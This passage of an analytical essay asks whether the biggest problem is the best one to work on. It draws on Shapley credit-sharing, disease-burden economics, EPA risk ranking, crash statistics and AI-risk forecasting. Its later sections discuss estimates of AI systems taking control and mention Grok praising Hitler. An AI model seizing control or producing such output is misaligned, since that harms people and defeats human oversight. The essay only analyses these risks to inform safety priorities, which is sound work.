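| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.375 | 0.5 |

When three teams try, each one's share of the chance of success is 87.5% divided by three, or about 29%. If a vaccine is worth 3, that share is worth 0.875, which is less than an attempt costs, so all three teams decide not to try. The post describes this same outcome as a danger of counterfactual reasoning. If a vaccine is worth 4, the share is worth 1.17 and all three go ahead, although the third attempt costs twice what it adds. The best number of teams is one if a vaccine is worth 3, and one or two if it is worth 4.

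The second case comes from the discussion below the post, where Vasco Grilo replied that the teams have other uses for their money. They should therefore compare value per dollar, not just check whether the share exceeds the cost. But the three teams have equal shares, so if they all decide at once, they will either all meet a given standard or all fail it.

When contributors are interchangeable, each one's Shapley share is the average result per contributor. The best number of contributors depends on how much the last one adds, which is less than the average when returns are diminishing. In Ann's first mission, for example, the average across the five rescuers is 20 lives, but the fifth adds none.

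The same problem weakens a more ambitious claim by Sempere, who argues informally that if all agents maximise Shapley value per dollar, they also achieve the most good per dollar in total. His proof treats every dollar as an agent and funds projects in order of Shapley value per dollar. That works for Alice and Bob, who have identical alternatives and projects of a fixed size. It fails when too many dollars go to a project with a high average value per dollar, or when contributors have different alternatives, as in the second rescue mission, where Ann could save fifty people elsewhere but the other three have nothing else to do.

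Shares also depend on how an analyst counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, with invented numbers, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccinating 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The reminders produce the same 500,000 extra vaccinations in both cases, at $0.20 each, so a donor deciding whether to pay for them shouldn't have to know how the government is organized.

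Supporters of Shapley values can limit them to people who haven't yet decided what to do. The forum post quotes Toby Ord as saying that Shapley values should apply when the other agents' decisions are still "live". If everyone else has already decided, the one remaining agent's Shapley value is the difference that agent makes. With this restriction, Ann chooses correctly in both missions, provided the other rescuers have already decided. But if all four people in the second mission are undecided, her share is still 25 lives against 50.

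### Two funders and a better joint project

Suppose the two funders have equal budgets, and each can afford one project. The research funder could pay for the research or for a separate project that saves 2.4 points. The policy funder could pay for the campaign or for a separate project that saves 0.8 points. For simplicity, assume the separate projects don't affect anything else.

| | Policy funder pays for the campaign | Policy funder pays for the separate project |
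|---|---|---|
| **Research funder pays for the research** | 3.6 | 1.52 |
| **Research funder pays for the separate project** | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The joint plan is best, saving 3.6 points. But if each funder expects the other to choose a separate project, neither will switch to the joint plan. The total would fall from 3.2 points to 1.52 if only the research funder switched to the research, and to 2.4 if only the policy funder switched to the campaign. They therefore save 0.4 points less than they would under the joint plan.

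Using Shapley shares of the joint project doesn't fix the failure in this case. The research adds 0.72 points if it comes first and 3.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.16. The campaign adds nothing if it comes first and 2.88 if it comes second, so its share is 1.44. The policy funder prefers the joint project, because 1.44 is more than 0.8, but the research funder rejects it, because 2.16 is less than 2.4.

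A better version of the calculation credits each funder with what it could have achieved alone, plus half of the 0.4 points that the joint plan gains over the separate projects. The shares are then 2.6 and 1.0, and both funders do better by cooperating. The same correction raises Ann's share in the second rescue mission to 62.5 lives, which is more than fifty.

This works only because somebody has already compared the best joint plan with the separate ones. To calculate the 0.4, the funders need to know that one plan saves 3.6 points and the other 3.2, and by then they know which plan to choose. They can get the same answer by comparing complete plans for the two budgets, without calculating any shares.

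The two funders can sometimes reach the joint plan without a formal agreement. The research funder should pay for the research if it thinks the policy funder is more than about 58% likely to pay for the campaign. The policy funder needs to be only about 28% sure that the research will be funded, because it gives up a less valuable project. A public commitment from the research funder might therefore be enough to bring about the joint plan.

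EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each make good use of only $10,000. If both donors pick a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that they pick the same one and leave the other with nothing. They could avoid this by calling each other to agree on who gives to which charity, which they could not work out by calculating credit.

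### Does taking part matter?

Parfit's other claims about groups may undermine his attack on shares. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, then neither shooter affects whether he dies, given what the other does. Parfit still holds that both act wrongly, because they belong to a set of people who together kill him. He likewise holds that an act that helps nobody by itself can be what someone ought to do, because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people.

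Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that this is inconsistent. Taking part seems not to matter in the first rescue mission, since Ann should leave a group that doesn't need her, but it seems to matter a great deal in the shooting. If being one of several killers can make an act wrong even when the act changes nothing, then perhaps being one of several rescuers gives Ann a reason to stand on the platform.

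Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that the share-of-the-total view claims much more than that taking part matters, since it makes Ann's presence on the platform worth 20 lives. Someone could think joining has a little value of its own without thinking it outweighs the ten people she could save elsewhere. Petersson also doubts that Parfit needs to give any value to mere participation. Each bullet was enough to kill the man, and that fact about the act itself may make it wrong.

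Parfit gives his own answer a few pages after the rescue missions. He says that a group is too large if one member could have held back without reducing the benefit, and that people who believe a group is or would become too large have no moral reason to join it. Five people on the platform is one too many, so Ann can go. This removes the conflict between the two rescue missions and his claim about groups that do good. But it only partly answers Eggleston's complaint, because it doesn't explain why being superfluous excuses a rescuer from helping but doesn't excuse a killer.

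Uncertainty makes the conflict rarer in practice. As Petersson reports, the philosopher Frank Jackson observed that neither killer could be certain that the other's bullet would kill the victim. Each therefore makes the death more likely, which is enough to condemn both without appealing to any principle about groups. A company that releases a dangerous system because it is sure a rival will do the same is in a similar position, since rivals sometimes change their plans.

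### Where dividing is the task

Shares are a more natural way to assign blame for past acts. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early language model, and release it publicly. The first release does all the damage, so each of the ten can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. The Shapley method blames each of them for a tenth of the damage. That is a sensible way to decide what each should pay in compensation, but stopping only one of them would still not prevent any of the damage.

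Even shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. According to Eggleston, American courts have held each party liable for all of an injury that can't be divided, including cases where either party's act would have been enough. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and a third hunter was hit. The court held both liable for all of his injuries, although possibly only one had hit him. Otherwise he would have had to prove which one it was.

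Shapley values can give people equal credit for very unequal contributions. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) compares two people who each hear about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter telephones Anna, who provides everything. Pamela telephones Anna and then provides half the money and half the work herself. If nothing would have happened without the call, Peter and Pamela each get half the credit for their project. Organisations could also increase their share by splitting up. Two necessary partners get half each, but if one splits into two bodies that are both necessary, its combined share rises to two thirds.

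Shares are more useful for reaching a bargain between people who want different things. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million in total, while the donor favored a total of up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less to its other donors, and SCI would still end up with $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7 million, so donors who were open about their plans did worse than those who hid them.

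Sempere suggests dividing the gain from cooperation equally, after allowing for what each side could have done alone. If the donor had no other good use for the money, half of the $1 million would add to SCI's total and half would go to GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity for poor people that GiveWell preferred once SCI had its $6 million. GiveWell had reached the same split. Sempere thinks this was harsh on the donor if the donor did have a good alternative, because a better alternative should bring a larger share of the benefit. The two funders with a joint project could use the same method if they cared about their own records as well as the total. The research funder could report 2.6 of the 3.6 points and the policy funder 1.0, and neither would have to explain to its board why it had given up a project that appeared to achieve more.

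## When the largest burden was not the best target in health, environmental and road safety policy

To test whether the biggest problem is also the best one to work on, an analyst needs to know how much harm each problem does and how much of it a given sum of money would prevent. Health researchers have spent decades collecting both kinds of figures. Environmental and road safety agencies have also had to choose which problems to work on, but with less complete evidence.

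Burden-of-disease studies usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Dying 20 years early counts as 20 DALYs, and living for eight years with a condition weighted at 0.25, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, counts as two. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) explains that early versions also gave extra weight to years lived between the ages of 20 and 40, and counted each future year as worth 3% less than the one before. *Global mortality, disability, and the contribution of risk factors* (Murray and Lopez, 1997) used DALYs to compare 107 disorders and ten risk factors worldwide.

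DALYs can also measure what a treatment achieves. Dividing a programme's cost by the DALYs it prevents gives the cost of each healthy year gained, so planners can rank diseases by burden and treatments by cost per healthy year.

### Best buys against big problems

In *Priority setting in health care*, Mooney, Irwig and Leeder (1997) argued that a health service should start from what it now spends on each programme, then ask whether moving $1,000 or $1 million from one programme to another would do more good. This calculation does not use the total burden of a disease. Spending more on a disease with a large burden might achieve nothing, while an affordable treatment works well against a disease with a small burden.

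They feared that burden studies would pull attention towards big problems and away from what they called the "best buys". They also thought the studies wasted the time of analysts who could be working out what treatments achieve. In their view, even people who care more about fairness than efficiency don't need burden totals, because a fair share of health care should depend on how much people could benefit from it.

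Williams (1999), in *Calculating the global burden of disease*, took the same position. Fox-Rushby quotes him as finding no link "either in theory or practice" between the total burden of a disease and anyone's capacity to reduce it. He allowed one limited exception for research, since nobody would want to spend vast sums eliminating a disease that contributes little to ill health. But he added that research can have other aims, such as easing symptoms or reducing the side effects of drugs. A cheap, successful project on a minor disease may also do more good than an expensive failure on a major one.

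Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *Burden of disease and priority setting*, argued that calculating disease burden is a poor use of scarce analysts' time, particularly in developing countries. The time required probably varies a good deal. Fox-Rushby cites an estimate that Australia's burden study took only one or two person-years, although the researchers who gave the estimate wanted far more resources for studying cost-effectiveness. Policymakers in Uganda found the methods complicated but the results helpful for advocacy and raising money.

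### The case for counting the burden

Murray and Lopez answered Williams in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* (2000). As Fox-Rushby describes their position, they didn't think decisions should depend on burden figures alone. They also pointed out that planners have to rely on estimates because so few health programmes have good evidence of cost-effectiveness. Williams thought this was a bad excuse. In *Comments on the response by Murray and Lopez* (2000), he warned that the shortage of evidence could perpetuate itself, because money spent on measuring burdens can't be spent on evaluating treatments.

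Williams seems right about where the next research grant should go. But a list of best buys can include only treatments that somebody has thought to evaluate. A burden study can help people notice neglected problems because it covers every disease, including those nobody has lobbied for, and counts illnesses such as depression that disable many more people than they kill.

A later dispute illustrates this use of burden figures, although it began as another criticism of them. Prabhat Jha and colleagues proposed five measures against chronic disease in poorer countries for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending aid money. They estimated that a tobacco tax would bring benefits worth 40 times its cost, and a combined pill for people who had already had a heart attack or stroke about four times its cost. Fox-Rushby (2012), in *Chronic Disease*, objected that starting from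 the burden of disease could have led them to overlook better value elsewhere.

Their own burden figures then led her to notice an omission from their list. Mental illness ranked first or second among chronic conditions in economic cost, depending on the method, yet they had proposed nothing for it. She found published estimates of $478 to $1,288 per healthy year for treating depression with older drugs. The combined heart pill cost about $700 and a campaign to reduce salt about $2,000, so depression treatment might well have belonged on the list.

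Burden also matters when a planner wants to make large changes. Musgrove and Fox-Rushby, in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Priority Setting*, accept that the total burden is irrelevant to small shifts of money. But health ministries have too few capable managers to run dozens of small programmes at once. Suppose a ministry has $10 million and enough managers for one new programme. One programme costs $5 per healthy year but can save only 10,000 healthy years before it runs out of patients. Another costs $20 per healthy year and can save 500,000. The more expensive programme would save 50 times as many healthy years with the managers and money available.

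### Burden and price side by side

Musgrove and Fox-Rushby wrote their chapter for the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a reference work that compared 319 interventions in low- and middle-income countries. The table lists some of the book's cost figures beside the burden of each disease in those countries in 2001. The project classed diseases as high-burden or low-burden, with the dividing line at 35 million DALYs.

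| Disease | Healthy years lost | Intervention | Cost per healthy year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | About 36 million | Six-month course of drugs taken under observation | $5–35 in most regions |
| Parkinson's disease | Under 35 million | Levodopa and carbidopa | $1,500 |
| Depression | About 43 million | Older antidepressants | $478–1,288 |
| Leishmaniasis | Under 35 million | Finding and treating cases | $9 |

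Tuberculosis ranks above Parkinson's disease in both rankings because it does more harm and is much cheaper to treat. It was killing nearly 2 million people a year, although a course of drugs that cured 95% of cases could cost as little as $10. By the time the World Health Organization declared a global emergency in 1993, studies had shown that the treatment was excellent value. Ten countries were using the short course of drugs in 1990, and more than 180 had adopted the full strategy by 2003.

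Depression does more harm than leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that sandflies spread, but $1 million would buy about 111,000 healthy years if spent on leishmaniasis and at most about 2,100 if spent on depression. The estimate for depression leaves out the benefits to patients' families, which may be considerable but would have to be enormous to close a gap of more than fiftyfold.

The cost of gaining a healthy year can vary widely even within a single disease. These countries lost about 72 million healthy years to ischaemic heart disease, twice as many as to tuberculosis. Giving aspirin and a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, after a heart attack cost less than $25 per healthy year gained. Adding bypass surgery to drug treatment cost more than $24,000. A minister who decided only to spend more on heart disease could therefore gain almost a thousand times as much health per dollar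 from one treatment as from the other.

The best use of a large budget depends on how much harm each measure can prevent, as well as its price. Making blood supplies and needles safer was one of the cheapest ways to fight HIV, at $4 to $51 per healthy year gained, but it could prevent only a small part of the harm. Antiretroviral drugs could prevent far more, and cost $350 to $500 per healthy year gained where the drugs were cheap and most patients kept taking them. A small budget should therefore go to blood and needle safety, but a large one would soon exhaust those opportunities and have to pay for treatment as well.

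The prices hold only for moderate expansions, because the last people in a programme are often the most expensive to reach. When Fox-Rushby checked Jha and colleagues' estimate for hepatitis B vaccination, she found benefits of seven times the cost. This rose to 13 times under more favourable assumptions about costs, coverage and timing, and fell to three times under less favourable ones, which included doubling the cost of the last ten percentage points of coverage.

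Some of the published cost estimates were wrong. In 2011 GiveWell reported that calculation errors in *Disease Control Priorities* had made treatment for intestinal worms look almost a hundred times cheaper than it was, at about $3 per healthy year instead of more than $300. An error that large could reverse the ranking of depression and leishmaniasis. Outsiders could find the error because they could check the inputs to the calculation.

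### Worst risks first?

In 1987, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the risks from the environmental problems it handled with the money and attention it gave each one. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, found that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than the staff's view of the largest risks. The staff thought indoor radon, hazardous air pollutants, climate change and damage to the ozone layer should all have been higher priorities.

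The EPA's Science Advisory Board followed with *Reducing Risk* in 1990. The head of the agency, William Reilly, made comparing risks a central part of how it set priorities, and all ten regional offices and many states then carried out comparisons of their own. A collection of essays on the subject in 1994 had the title *Worst Things First?*

Critics were right to question that rule, but the Science Advisory Board hadn't proposed it in such a simple form. It recommended that the EPA look for the opportunities that would reduce risk the most. But risks were easier to rank than opportunities, and most of the comparisons ranked the risks that remained under existing controls.

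In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt uses three hypothetical risks to show that an agency that addresses the largest risks first can leave its best opportunity until last.

The ranking also depends on how broadly an agency defines each problem, just as the share of deaths due to the "environment" depended on how broadly that word was defined. Hammitt would largely avoid this by ranking specific actions, because an analyst can group actions that give similar value for money.

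Hammitt still sees a use for ranking risks by size. To rank actions, an agency has to know what they cost, how well they work and whether they make other risks worse. When it lacks that information, size can be a useful substitute, provided that larger risks also tend to be cheaper to reduce at the margin. This is more likely when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each risk.

The health figures give reason not to assume that this condition holds. In *Disease Control Priorities*, the cost of gaining a healthy year of life ranged from less than $10 to more than $20,000 among high-burden diseases, and the range was similar among low-burden ones. Knowing whether a disease's burden was high or low would have helped a planner very little in judging the value of a particular treatment.

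A mismatch between the size of a risk and the attention it gets is not necessarily a mistake. In a national survey that Hammitt describes, Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian asked people to choose between life-saving programmes. In some comparisons, the typical respondent preferred reducing radon in homes to banning smoking at work only if the radon programme saved twice as many lives. Respondents cared whether people could control a risk themselves and whether the government was the right body to deal with it. The EPA's neglect of radon may therefore have reflected public values as well as public ignorance. Hammitt accepts that ranking risks can be worthwhile for educating people or reaching a political agreement, but he would rank actions when the aim is to reduce risk as much as possible.

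The gains from choosing better actions can be large. Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard collected cost estimates for more than 500 ways of saving lives in the United States, including medical treatments, injury prevention and controls on toxic substances. They had enough information on 185 of these to compare actual spending with the best use of the same money. The country was spending $21.4 billion a year on them and saving 592,000 years of life. Moving money to the most cost-effective options would have saved another 636,000, more than doubling the total. This suggests that an agency can lose half the possible benefit by paying too little attention to what each action achieves. It doesn't measure the loss from ranking problems by size, because nobody had set the original budgets that way.

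### Driver error and automated cars

In road safety, people have mistaken the share of crashes blamed on a cause for the share that targeting it could prevent. Advocates of automated vehicles have often cited the claim that driver error causes 94% of crashes, which seems to imply that replacing drivers would prevent nearly all of them.

The figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which US government investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. In a short summary of the results published in 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in about 2% and to the environment in another 2%, with the rest unknown.

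The critical reason is usually the last failure in the chain before a crash. The summary warned readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend, the whole crash is attributed to the driver and none of it to the lighting. The three-cause example had the same problem when each catastrophe was attributed to a single pathway, because racing then received no share.

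In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, used the same survey to estimate how many crashes automated vehicles would prevent. Its researchers assumed that every vehicle on the road drove itself, and that these vehicles would perceive everything correctly and could not be impaired by alcohol, illness or sleep, but would otherwise take the same risks as human drivers.

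Mistakes in perception alone accounted for 24% of the crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. Automated vehicles would therefore prevent about a third of crashes under these assumptions. Many of the other crashes involved speeding, aggressive driving or a wrong guess about what another driver would do. An automated car could make the same errors if its designers prioritized travel time over safety.

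The 94% figure is based on who failed last in each crash, while the 34% figure estimates the effect of a particular kind of car. The difference does not reflect a disagreement over what happened in the crashes. A different kind of car would give a different estimate, as the Institute recognised when it urged designers to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences for speed and convenience.

Data from real driving are now available to check the estimate. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The company was studying its own cars and the number of such crashes was small, so the true reduction could be quite different. But if cautious automated cars do turn out to prevent far more than a third of serious crashes, the reason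 will be how they drive, which no one could have predicted from the 94% figure.

Blaming drivers can also distract from remedies that don't involve replacing them. *Disease Control Priorities* estimated that speed bumps at the most dangerous junctions cost less than $5 per healthy year gained, while random breath testing of drivers cost between $973 and $1,856 in most regions. Higher penalties and better enforcement of speed limits also target drivers, but they were only slightly worse value than the speed bumps. A government couldn't have used the drivers' share of the blame to choose among these measures.

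### What repeated outcomes make possible

Deaths from tuberculosis, polluted air and car crashes happen often enough for researchers to count them, change something and count again. A health ministry can offer a treatment in some districts before others. A city can install speed bumps at ten junctions and compare them with similar junctions that have none.

Repetition also makes it worthwhile to try things that will probably fail. Hammitt illustrates this with cleaning contaminated land. Suppose the standard method always removes 60% of the risk from a site, while a new method that costs the same has a 50% chance of removing all the risk and otherwise removes none. With only one site to clean, the standard method is better.

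With ten similar sites, the standard method would remove as much risk as cleaning six of them completely. If the agency tries the new method at the first site and it works, it can clean all ten. If it fails, using the standard method at the other nine still removes as much risk as cleaning 5.4 sites. The average of these two results is 7.7, so the agency should try the new method even though it will do less good on average at the first site. This assumes that the result at the first site shows whether the method will work at the others.

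New observations can lead analysts to change how they measure progress, as well as the methods they use. Analysts originally judged policies on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, by their effect on the layer's average thickness. They couldn't easily predict more important outcomes, such as the number of extra skin cancers. After scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which the models had not predicted, analysts switched to measuring policies by the amount of chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere, because these substances destroy ozone.

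No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no such series of cases from which to measure how well a policy prevents them. A first one might also leave no opportunity to apply its lessons. Researchers can study smaller failures, but they then have to judge whether a measure that prevents those would also prevent a catastrophe.

When evidence about interventions is scarce, the case for falling back on the size of a problem is weaker for AI risk than for disease. Murray and Lopez could defend burden figures partly because the deaths and illnesses had actually happened, even if records were poor and the estimates rough. Someone who says that misalignment accounts for half the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such events to count. That share is a forecast, and it may be no more reliable than a forecast of what a particular policy would achieve.

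## Arguments from risk shares in AI safety

There are no AI catastrophes to count, so analysts who want to divide the risk among causes have to ask people what they expect. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 answered. They asked how a catastrophe would come about, while earlier surveys, including two described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, had covered how likely one was. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else.

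### What the researchers' answers add up to

The question assumed a catastrophe, so the answers are shares of the risk. Someone who thought a catastrophe almost impossible could have given the same answers as someone who thought it nearly certain. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios".

Those medians add up to 82.5% at most, so they aren't a division of the risk. Each respondent's answers should add up to 100%, but the medians of those answers needn't. This affects the figure a funder would probably want most, the share of the risk that comes from powerful misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. Three of the five scenarios involve this, and their medians add up to no more than 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three scenarios and then took the median, it was 50%.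 The same replies could therefore support the claim that misalignment accounts for half the risk or the claim that it accounts for little more than a third.

The means (15% to 18% for each scenario and 25% for the rest) don't have this fault, but they don't show how much respondents disagreed. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one option. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

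The scenarios also overlapped, which Clarke and colleagues list among the survey's limitations. Their definition of an AI catastrophe covered cases where AI was only a significant risk factor. One reader pointed out that it seemed to cover a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if an aligned AI would have prevented the war. The researchers had meant to include such cases, but agreed that they should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected that the total mixed harm from too much AI with harm from too little, so nobody could use it to decide whether to fund AI research or shut it down. One of the researchers replied that they had wanted to know what people thought would go wrong, and that views on interventions would need a different survey.

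They did hope the answers would help people decide which scenarios to analyse in more detail. That seems a fair use of the answers, since it leads only to further analysis.

A scenario's share of the total risk can change even when the danger it poses stays the same. Since starting work in the field, 69% of the respondents had lowered their probability for the best-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes over. Clarke and colleagues warn that some of them may find the scenario as plausible as ever but expect another catastrophe to happen first.

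More recent opinions are mostly rankings. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ranks five problems from most to least worrying: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of jobs, and misuse by weak actors such as terrorists. This order can't be converted into percentages. The problems also overlap, because Kokotajlo expects people who lose their jobs to lose political power too, which is one way power becomes concentrated.

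In an informal poll at a summit on existential security, sixteen people ranked problems by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. This ranking is closer to the marginal question because it concerns what to do, but sixteen self-selected respondents can't represent the field.

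### Which worlds to prepare for

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described several plans for dealing with misalignment, each suited to a different level of political will. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) summarises the two ends of his range. Plan D is roughly the present situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. Plan A is a strong, properly enforced international agreement with a slowdown in AI development. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that AI systems would take over in about 45% of Plan D worlds and 7% of Plan A worlds. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

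The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which Greenblatt worked on, describes in detail a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it, giving something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

For simplicity, suppose Plan A has a 10% chance and Plan D happens otherwise. Plan D worlds then contribute 40.5 percentage points of takeover risk (90% of 45) and Plan A worlds contribute 1.9 (10% of 19). Almost 96% of the risk lies in worlds where governments do very little. Someone who allocates effort by risk share would prepare for those worlds by developing safety measures that a handful of people could carry out inside a company in a hurry.

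But people can also try to change which world we end up in. Each change below would lower total risk by 0.26 points.

| Aim of the work | Change that lowers total risk by 0.26 points |
|---|---|
| Make Plan A more likely | Its chance rises from 10% to 11% |
| Make Plan D worlds safer | Takeover risk in them falls from 45% to 44.7% |
| Make Plan A worlds safer | Takeover risk in them falls from 19% to 16.4% |

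The first row has no counterpart in the division of the risk, because nobody would list "the chance of Plan A" as a cause. Setting a budget directly from the 96% therefore assumes that political will is fixed. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* makes this criticism of Greenblatt's framework and says that political will should be something to work on. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, and acknowledges having a stake in the answer.

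The case for politics is better than that admission might suggest. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time for. If he is right, a 41st measure won't do much good in a Plan D world, but one that companies could adopt with almost no effort might help, such as the shared library of ready-made safeguards that the post suggests.

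The argument is weakest where it infers the effect of a campaign from Greenblatt's two estimates, because they compare worlds that would differ in many ways. A world that signs a strict agreement probably already has frightened governments and careful companies, which would make it safer even without the agreement. A campaign that barely got an agreement through a reluctant government might therefore lower takeover risk by much less than the 26-point gap between the estimates. The table also doesn't show how hard each change would be to achieve. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point may be far harder than lowering takeover risk in Plan D worlds by 0.3 points.

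A campaign could even do harm. According to the post, Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early regulation would lock in bad rules. The post also mentions Richard Ngo's worry that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can encourage people to race or to found new AI companies. It replies that campaigners now have plenty of specific things to ask for, but this is a good reply only if they ask for the right ones.

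#### Preparing to be lucky

Some people would put most of their effort into the unlikely worlds. A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks that if the leading companies carry on roughly as they are, the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is 98%. The sensible thing, in this commenter's view, is to prepare mainly for unlikely futures in which political will suddenly appears, so that a good enough plan is ready when it does. (The commenter doesn't think Plan A is good enough, because it would let researchers keep publishing ideas that might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware.)

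Suppose a fixed amount of work halves the odds of takeover in whichever kind of world it prepares for. Suppose also that ordinary worlds have a 90% chance of happening and a 98% risk of takeover, while lucky worlds have a 10% chance of happening and a 50% risk. Halving the odds in either kind of world lowers total risk by about 1.7 percentage points. The work is therefore worth the same in both, even though ordinary worlds contain almost 18 times as much of the risk.

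With Greenblatt's figures, the answer is quite different. Halving the odds lowers the risk by 16 points in a Plan D world and 8.5 in a Plan A world. Once we allow for how likely each world is, preparing for Plan D does about 17 times as much good. So people who agree that political will is unlikely can still disagree about whether to prepare for it if they differ on how hopeless the other worlds are.

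The calculation leaves out timing, which probably favours Plan D further. In a Plan A world, many researchers would have years to redo or improve on whatever somebody writes today, while in a Plan D world there may be no time to replace it. An exception would be work that has to exist before an agreement is possible, such as ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

### Problems that somebody will fix anyway

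Greenblatt's plans raise the question of how hard other people will try, and Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, considers which problems they will try to solve. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system while it is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well release the system before it is solved.

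Dai's examples of legible problems include a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that says it wants to wipe out humanity. Few companies would knowingly sell either. The first could be very dangerous, so someone who allocated money by the size of the danger would give that problem plenty. Dai argues that work on legible problems has little value for reducing existential risk and may do harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution before they release powerful AI, finding one sooner means they release it sooner, and everybody has less time for the problems they haven't noticed.

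To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose each extra year before release lowers the risk from illegible problems by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that a research project would solve a legible problem six months earlier.

- If leaders would wait for the solution, the project brings release forward by six months and raises the risk by 0.75 points.
- If they would release on the same date in any case, the project makes the system safer and lowers the risk by, say, 1 point.

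The project reduces risk on average only if the chance that leaders would wait is below about 57%.

A risk share already accounts for the work people are expected to do, so a legible problem has a share of zero if leaders are certain to wait until it is solved, however dangerous it would otherwise be. The project here raises the risk by 0.75 points, so even a share of zero would mislead a funder into thinking it merely useless.

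Dai also concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait until somebody solves it. It may even be better than working on the solution directly, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see. Once a problem is legible, the value of working on it can turn negative, so researchers should be ready to move on at that point.

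All of this depends on leaders waiting, and several readers doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" incident. Others expected competition to push leaders into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Dai replied that his argument still holds for whichever problems do delay a release. That is correct, but it makes the claim much narrower. "Legible" problems are easy to recognise, at least roughly, but to identify problems that will delay a release, a funder has to predict how a particular company will behave under pressure. Many well-understood problems may not delay a release.

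Dai wrote the post after hearing, with unease, that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader replied that Carlsmith's work would include the model spec, a document that sets out how the company's AI should behave, and that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay anything because of a mediocre spec. Without Carlsmith, the reader argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse spec. If that's right, his work addresses a well-understood problem without making dangerous AI arrive any sooner.

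The same reader argued that problems usually get easier to solve as they become legible. Researchers can run experiments once a dangerous tendency shows up in real systems, so the most useful time to work on it may be just before AI becomes dangerously capable. Dai had assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally tractable when comparing them. If tractability tends to rise with legibility, that comparison will seldom apply, although more people will also be working on a problem once it is legible.

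Working on easy problems may also help researchers solve hard ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on training AI systems from human feedback. In this version, aligning present models may teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader thought that progress on a legible problem can instead make an illegible one worse, and that training from human feedback is the main example.

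A more sympathetic reader considered the argument an application of replaceability, the idea that work does little good if somebody else would have done it anyway. In this reader's view, most safety researchers already accept the principle but disagree about which problems company leaders will have recognised by the time it matters. Dai thinks leaders already see most of the practical problems and will keep missing the philosophical ones, while many practical researchers think leaders still don't see the practical ones.

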